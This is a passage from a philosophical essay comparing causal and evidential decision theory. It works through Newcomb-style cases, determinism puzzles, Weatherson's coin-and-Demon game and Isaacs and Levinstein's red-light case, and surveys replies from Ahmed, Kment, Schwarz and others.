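Cian Dorr argued in 2016 that we should not posit the small miracle. On his view, if Suzie had acted differently, the laws would have held without exception and the past would have been slightly different all the way back. Combined with the Gibbard-Harper rule, this view gives the advice that Ahmed wants. If Suzie raised her hand, P would be false, so she should take Bet 2. If you denied L, L would still be true, so you should affirm it.

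According to Schwarz, Ahmed objects that such a theory does not deserve to be called causal. The past would have been different if Suzie had raised her hand, but not because she raised it.

Hedden would not call counterfactual theories "causal". Gallow would, and notes that philosophers still disagree about the roles that causation and counterfactuals played in the early theories. At least one causalist, Howard Sobel, explicitly included causation in his formula. In his theory, which Schwarz describes in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, an outcome counts towards an act only if it is the case anyway and would remain so, or if the act would cause it. Schwarz considers this theory untenable and says it is the kind that Ahmed's 2014 book attacks.

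A rule based only on what each act causes would be worse still, as Kment shows with another button case. You and Mary each have a button, and the world will improve tomorrow if either of you presses. You are certain that Mary will press hers later today. If you press first, you disconnect her button and cause the improvement yourself; otherwise, she causes it. You don't care who causes it, so you have no reason to press, yet the rule requires you to. A counterfactual rule correctly treats the two options as equal, because the world would improve either way. Causalists therefore have a good reason to use counterfactuals that is unrelated to determinism, and it seems unfair to disqualify Dorr's version for relying on them.

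The proposal that a deliberator should sometimes treat the past as hers to choose has other problems. Schwarz asks what is supposed to be good about lowering your hand if nothing good happens as a result. Kment changes Suzie's bet so that it concerns the past as it actually was, combined with whatever laws would hold if she acted differently. On Dorr's view those laws would be the actual ones, so the truth of the new proposition does not depend on her act. Bet 1 therefore comes out $9 ahead again, even though it is still certain to lose.

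Kment's own solution is to evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts it does not affect, including the past and the laws. If these are compatible with Suzie's raising her hand, then under determinism they require it, so P is false and Bet 1 loses. Kment considers it a kind of wishful thinking to imagine her raising her hand when the past and the laws rule it out.

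On the resulting hybrid theory, you should follow EDT if you are certain that facts beyond your influence determine your act, and CDT if you are certain that they do not. If you are uncertain, you take a weighted average of the two. How many boxes you should take in Newcomb's problem then depends, oddly, on what you think about determinism.

Kment also parts company with Ahmed in some cases. Suppose you have three hypotheses about L:

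| Hypothesis | Your credence |
|---|---|
| L is true, and with the past it determines that you will deny L | 60% |
| L is true, and with the past it determines that you will affirm L | 10% |
| L is false, and the laws leave your choice to chance | 30% |

If affirming L is possible, you can rule out the first hypothesis, which makes L only 25% likely to be true (0.1 ÷ 0.4). If denying L is possible, you can rule out the second, which makes L about 33% likely to be false (0.3 ÷ 0.9). So Kment tells you to deny L, even though you are 70% confident that it is true. He finds this plausible on reflection, but many people would consider it an objection to his view.

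### Elga's dilemma

According to Schwarz, you have no influence over the past or the laws of nature, but together they entail what you will do. So you can't hold both fixed and vary your act.

Adam Elga turned this into a proof in 2022, and Fusco sets it out in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*. Let D be a deterministic theory that you are confident is true. In Elga's first problem, you win a prize if you raise your hand and D is true, or if you don't raise it and D is false. You should presumably raise it. His second is a Newcomb problem. Let H be the proposition that the state of the early universe, together with D, implies that you will raise your hand. You get $1 million if H is true, and another $1,000 if you don't raise your hand. Causalists say you should take the $1,000.

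You can get the first answer by remaining, for example, 90% confident of D whichever act you suppose. If you suppose that you raise your hand, D implies H, so H is at least 90% likely. If you suppose that you don't, D implies that H is false, so H is at most 10% likely. In the second problem, raising your hand is therefore worth at least $900,000 and not raising it at most $101,000, so you should give up the $1,000. Elga proved that no way of supposing an act can give causalists both answers, whatever the size of the prizes, as long as it gives no credence to impossible combinations of D, H and the act.

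Fusco replies that your credences in the two problems need not be the same by the time you act. Suppose a reliable predictor has left you $10 in Hoboken if she foresaw that you would stay there, or $15 in Secaucus if she foresaw that you would take the bus. You start out 75% confident that you will stay, so you expect $7.50 from staying and $3.75 from going. But once you are more than 40% confident that you will go, going looks better. Whichever you choose, you will end up thinking you chose well. Now suppose instead that a different predictor has put $20 in your bank account if she foresaw that you would stay, and that $5 awaits you in Secaucus regardless. Then you should go. So you can start with the same credences in both problems, but stay in the first and go in the second. Fusco thinks causalists can treat Elga's two problems similarly, becoming confident of H in the first and of not-H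 in the second.

This shows that Elga's proof assumes more than it seems to, but it may not be enough to save the first answer. Suppose you have become almost certain that you will raise your hand, and so almost certain of H. Now suppose you don't raise it, and hold H fixed because it concerns the past. D must then be false, so not raising your hand would also have won the prize. Raising it therefore never does better, however confident you become. To avoid this, Fusco would have to hold D fixed too, and so give credence to one of the impossible combinations. She says she need not decide whether the past or the laws would have been different, but the value of not raising your hand seems to depend on which it is.

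The causalist James Joyce argued in 2016 that if D is true you do not face a real decision, because one of your options is impossible, so you can ignore the possibility that D is true when choosing. According to Schwarz, this leads Joyce to accept that you should deny the theory you believe. Schwarz is tempted to say there is no fact about what you should do in such cases. That avoids bad advice, but it is open to Ahmed's complaint that CDT would then be of no use to people who believe in determinism.

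EDT also faces an awkward case. Suppose you have strong evidence for L, and for the claim that L and the early universe together entail that you will answer "yes" to the next question. That question is whether L and this claim are both true. If you answer "no", they can't both be true, so your answer is certain to be correct, whereas "yes" is only very likely to be. Schwarz points out that under EDT you should therefore answer "no", against all your evidence. An evidentialist can reply that everyone who answers "no" is right, just as everyone who takes Bet 2 wins. But her reason for denying something she is nearly certain of would be that she thinks its truth is up to her, and few people will find that as easy to accept as turning down Bet 1.

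## Does good decision-making need causal beliefs at all?

### The argument from simplicity

Ahmed uses versions of Suzie's bet and of the choice to affirm or deny L again in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, as part of a more general argument. EDT is simpler than CDT because it doesn't need hypotheses about what depends causally on what, and Ahmed thinks we should prefer it unless CDT's recommendations are better in some case.

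You can accept Ahmed's view without giving up causal beliefs. If you know that bleach is poisonous, you will expect to be ill if you drink it, and under evidential decision theory (EDT) that expectation is enough reason not to. Your causal belief plays no special role here, because it only helps you form an expectation, as any other belief might. Ahmed argues that causal belief never plays a special role, and in his preface he describes this argument as consisting largely of "schemes for extracting money from the people who think it does".

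Ahmed looks for a case in which CDT leads to a better choice than EDT, and thinks he finds none. He argues that the two rules lead to the same choice in the medical cases and in most similar cases from economics and psychology, so causal beliefs make no difference there. In the deterministic cases the rules lead to different choices, and he thinks EDT is right.

In a 2014 paper with Adam Caulton, Ahmed argued that anyone who follows CDT and regards the correlations between entangled quantum particles as non-causal would bet against well-confirmed predictions of quantum theory. Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper, in *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, reply that CDT may use every lawlike correlation, causal or not, so it recommends the same bets as evidential decision theory.

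### The Prisoners' Dilemma

Ahmed does accept one kind of realistic case in which the rules conflict. In a Prisoners' Dilemma, each of two people does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither is selfish than if both are. In Ahmed's version, Alice and Bob sit facing opposite directions, each with $1,000 within reach. Each receives $1 million if and only if the other leaves their $1,000 alone.

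| Alice's winnings | Bob leaves his $1,000 | Bob takes his $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice leaves hers | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Alice takes hers | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

This is the table for Newcomb's problem, with Bob in place of the predictor. Alice cannot influence Bob, so CDT recommends taking the $1,000. But if she is 60% confident that Bob will do whatever she does, leaving the money is worth 0.6 × $1,000,000 = $600,000, and taking it is worth 0.4 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $401,000. EDT therefore recommends leaving it, as it does whenever her confidence is above 50.05%.

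Psychologists have found that people treat their own choices as a guide to what others would choose, and call this the false consensus effect. Ahmed argues that this need not be irrational, despite the name. The tickle defence doesn't always remove the conflict. Alice may know exactly what she wants, but she may resemble Bob in how she reasons from her wants to a decision. She can't tell how that reasoning will end until she has gone through it.

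So Ahmed cannot rely on simplicity alone. If leaving the $1,000 were plainly foolish, CDT would give better advice in this case. Schwarz, though a causalist, thinks neither answer is obviously wrong. The case is also hard to judge by intuition, because many people would leave the money out of decency towards Bob, whereas the example assumes that Alice cares only about her own winnings.

### Two choices in a row

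In his review, Weirich praises Ahmed's precision and recommends the book to all decision theorists, but he also offers replies for causalists. The most interesting one concerns Ahmed's Newcomb-Insurance problem. A transparent box is empty, and an opaque box holds $100 if a predictor foresaw that you would take only the opaque box. Before opening it, you must bet on whether the prediction was right. If you bet that it was right, you win $25 or lose $75. If you bet that it was wrong, you win $75 or lose $25.

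| Your two choices | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

Once you have chosen your boxes, you will be confident that the predictor was right, so you will bet "right" under either rule. Suppose you foresee this, and think the predictor probably expected you to take both boxes. CDT then recommends taking both, and you leave with $25. If you had taken one box and bet "wrong", you would have left with $75, whatever the prediction was. An evidentialist takes one box, bets "right" and, with a 99% accurate predictor, can expect $123.

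Causalists often defend two-boxing by saying that one-boxers could have done better in the situation they were in. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this reasoning for a single choice should accept it for a pair of choices, and that CDT then fails the same test its defenders apply to one-boxing. Weirich answers that you directly control only the choice in front of you. You control a pair of choices only by making each in turn, so the pair is rational if each choice in it is.

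This position is consistent and gives causalists the motive that Ahmed doubts they have. But it weakens the simplest argument for taking both boxes. If you can rationally leave with $25 when another choice would have brought you $75 whatever the predictor did, then the fact that another choice would have made you richer either way does not always show that you chose badly.

### Who ends up richer?

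Ahmed and Price (2012), in *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'*, turn the evidentialists' old taunt into an argument. People who take one box in Newcomb's problem get more on average than people who take both, and everyone can see this. Taking one box therefore foreseeably does better, and CDT commits its followers to the worse option. Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to take one box.

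Two-boxers accept the statistics. Lewis says in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that whether or not the million is already there, we have no choice between taking it and leaving it. Ahmed agrees that, given what is in the boxes, you would always get more by taking both, but he thinks this is irrelevant. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, thinks it is what matters, because practical rationality is about making the best of the situation you are in.

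The philosopher Frank Arntzenius tried to turn the argument against EDT with a baseball example. In it, the Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time, and you can bet on either team before each game.

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | win $1 | lose $2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | lose $1 | win $2 |

Just before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether your bet will win. If it will, you would get $2 by backing the Red Sox or $1 by backing the Yankees. If it won't, you would lose $1 on the Red Sox or $2 on the Yankees. The Red Sox bet is better in both cases, so under EDT you always take it. But the Red Sox win only 10% of games, so you lose an average of 70 cents a game (0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1). Under CDT you back the Yankees and gain an average of 70 cents.

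Ahmed and Price object that the example is subtly incoherent, and that Arntzenius averages over the wrong set of bets. Once you know that your next bet will win, only the payoffs of winning bets matter, and those are higher on the Red Sox. Schwarz replies that if we may only compare people who have the same information, we are already assuming EDT. He would rather compare people whose boxes have the same contents, among whom two-boxers end up $1,000 richer, but he admits that this begs the question too. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow suggests that causalists measure how much wealth your choices create in the long run rather than how much you end up with.

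Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a game in which EDT does worse even though no one tells the player whether she will win. A fair coin lands, and a player called Chooser sees it but a Demon does not. Chooser announces "Up" or "Down", and the Demon then tries to guess how the coin landed. He has already predicted her strategy, meaning what she would announce after heads and after tails, and his predictions are almost never wrong. If her announcement surprises him or gives him no information, he guesses at random. Chooser's payoffs are as follows.

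| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone should announce Up. The better announcement after tails depends on which one the Demon predicted she would make. If he predicted Up, he has to guess at random, so Up is worth 34 on average and Down 22. If he predicted Down, he will take Up as a sign of heads and Down as a sign of tails, so Up pays 40 and Down pays 44.

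| After tails | Demon predicted Up | Demon predicted Down |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 34 | 40 |
| Down | 22 | 44 |

An evidentialist expects the Demon to have predicted her correctly. She compares 34 with 44 and announces Down. But this means that when she announces Up after heads, she gives the coin away and gets only 40. Her average over both results is 42. Gallow's version of CDT compares the sums of the rows, 74 and 66, and recommends Up. Someone who follows it announces Up every time, so the Demon learns nothing, and she averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) ÷ 4 = 127. (Some other versions of CDT agree with EDT here, so the case doesn't show that causalists in general end up richer.)

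An evidentialist could point out that after tails, the only case where the two theories disagree, she gets 44 and her rival gets 34. After heads, she makes the same announcement as everyone else but gets less because of what she would have done after tails. This is a fair point, but it closely resembles the two-boxer's complaint that she chose well and the predictor had already penalised her for being the sort of person who two-boxes.

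Ian Wells published a case in which evidentialists end up poorer than followers of every version of CDT. Ahmed answered in 2020 that the two groups face different decisions, because they have different evidence about what they will do later. Weatherson replies that, by this reasoning, one-boxers and two-boxers would also face different decisions in Newcomb's problem, since two-boxers expect the opaque box to be empty and one-boxers expect it to be full.

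Weatherson also shows how easily these comparisons reverse. If we replace the 400 in his game with any figure below 60, the evidentialist ends up richer. Yet that figure matters only after heads, when both players announce Up anyway, and neither considers it when deciding what to do after tails.

Average returns can show which disposition would have been most profitable to have before anyone made a prediction. Causalists agree that you should turn yourself into a one-boxer before the predictor examines you, if you can. Likewise, an evidentialist should commit herself, if she can, to announcing Up before Weatherson's coin lands. Neither concession settles what to do once the prediction has been made. So Ahmed and Price's argument does not establish that one-boxing is rational, but the case in Ahmed's book can be made without it. If Newcomb's problem favours neither theory, he can still appeal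 to simplicity.

### Leaving the computer alone

Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues that EDT has trouble with a much more ordinary decision. Your computer works most of the time but sometimes freezes. You don't know how to repair it, and there is no repair shop nearby. You should obviously leave it alone, for two reasons:

1. Leaving it alone will not change the chance that it works.
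2. Tinkering with it will lower that chance.

Vassend thinks an evidentialist has to express these claims by comparing credences. The first becomes "my credence that the computer will work is the same if I leave it alone as it is now", and the second becomes "my credence is lower if I tinker than it is now". But your present credence should be an average of your credences given each act, weighted by how likely you are to do it. If one of these equals the average and all the others are below it, the average is below itself, which is impossible. (The only escape is to be certain already that you will not tinker.)

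Say the computer freezes about once every three weeks, so it has a 2/3 chance of getting through the next week if you leave it alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tinkering would cut this chance to 1/3, and that you are 75% confident you will leave it alone. Your overall credence that it will work is then 0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 1/3, or about 58%. Leaving it alone raises this to 67%, so it counts as good news, although it does nothing to the computer.

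EDT's recommendation is therefore correct, since 67% is better than 33%. Vassend acknowledges that an evidentialist can reject the first claim, but he thinks doing so has a drawback, because you can no longer set your present credence by the computer's past record without first considering how likely you are to interfere.

That seems to be the right result, though. If there is a good chance that you will take a screwdriver to your computer tonight, you should be less confident than usual that it will work next week. The past record comes from weeks when nobody tinkered with the computer, so an evidentialist can use it to judge how likely the computer is to work if you leave it alone.

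Vassend's other example is harder to answer in this way. A machine works only when two parts, U and X, are in matching states. U is equally likely to be in either of two states, and X copies it, say, 90% of the time. Left alone, the machine works 90% of the time, and this is also true of just the occasions when X is in its first state. If you force X into its first state by hand, it no longer copies U, so the machine works only half the time. Someone who relied on the correlation would think setting X by hand does no harm.

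The evidentialist should say that setting X by hand is a different act from finding X in that state, and that her credence given the act should be 50%. If she has seen people set similar parts by hand, she can get this figure from experience. If she hasn't, she seems to need causal knowledge, namely that X normally responds to U and that setting it by hand would interrupt this. Vassend argues that if evidentialists may use such knowledge whenever they like, they can match any advice CDT gives, and no dispute remains.

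This goes too far, because an evidentialist has to take account of all her evidence, including the evidence her own act provides about the past. In Newcomb's problem she may know everything about what causes what and still expect the million only if she takes one box. So Vassend gives a good reason to think we need causal beliefs to work out what to expect from unfamiliar acts, but he doesn't show that we need to consult them again afterwards, as CDT requires.

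### Paying for a red light

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe a case in which EDT does seem to give bad advice. John's captors have tossed a fair coin in private. They will free him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. Meanwhile, he spends two rounds in a cell, and a light flashes in each. The light is red with a probability of 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads, and otherwise it is green. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to guarantee that the light is red in any later round. His captors then erase his memory of the round. He is certain that he decides the same way every time he sees red.

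John sees a red light. Paying cannot affect the coin, and no later decision will depend on what he sees, so he should keep his dollar. But a red light is weaker evidence of torture if he is someone who pays, because his payments produce extra red lights whichever way the coin landed.

| | Average number of red lights if tails | Average number of red lights if heads | Credence in torture on seeing red |
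|---|---|---|---|
| John refuses to pay | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 ÷ 2.0 = 90% |
| John pays | 1.89 | 0.29 | 1.89 ÷ 2.18 = 86.7% |

If John pays, he becomes about three percentage points less confident that he faces torture. That is easily worth a dollar to him, so under EDT he should pay. Yet people who pay are tortured just as often as people who refuse, and they are a dollar poorer. Isaacs and Levinstein conclude that Lewis was right to compare evidentialists to ostriches, and that here the question "why ain'cha rich?" counts against EDT.

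John's case is more damaging than the one in which an evidentialist pays $100,000 not to see inside the opaque box, because her payment protects a later choice and his protects nothing. She also can't dismiss his case as a disguised argument for two-boxing. On functional decision theory, you choose as if you were settling what your decision procedure does wherever anyone runs or simulates it. This theory recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem but, like CDT, recommends that John not pay.

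An evidentialist could dispute the probabilities. Some philosophers hold that, since John doesn't know which round he is in, he should learn from seeing red only that he sees red at least once. On this view, his credence in torture is about 84% whether or not he pays, so he has no reason to pay. Isaacs and Levinstein respond by adding a second coin that makes one of the lights bright and the other dim. John then cannot have the same experience twice, and the figures in the table apply on all the main theories of how to reason about where you are in time.

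Ahmed has argued that a theory deserves the ostrich comparison only if it recommends manipulating your beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes you think everything is wonderful. EDT does not recommend this. But his argument only shows that the comparison is the wrong label for John's mistake, which still leaves him a dollar poorer.

A better answer uses Jeffrey's ratificationism. Once John has decided to pay, he is 86.7% confident of torture whether or not he hands over this dollar, so he does better to keep it. If he has decided to refuse, paying would also gain him nothing. So refusing is the only choice he can stand by. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that ratificationism would probably change the verdict, but they object that it rules out every option in some other decisions. It would be especially awkward for Ahmed, because it leads an evidentialist to take both boxes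 in Newcomb's problem and brings back the instability he complained of in "Causation and Decision".

An evidentialist could instead follow whichever policy looked best before the first light flashed. At that point the chance of torture is 50% under either policy, so John should plan to refuse, and he can still plan to take one box in Newcomb's problem. But this approach also requires taking one box when both boxes are transparent, because the predictor leaves the million only for people who would do so. You would have to leave behind $1,000 that you can see, even when you can also see the million, and Ahmed agrees with causalists that you should take both boxes.
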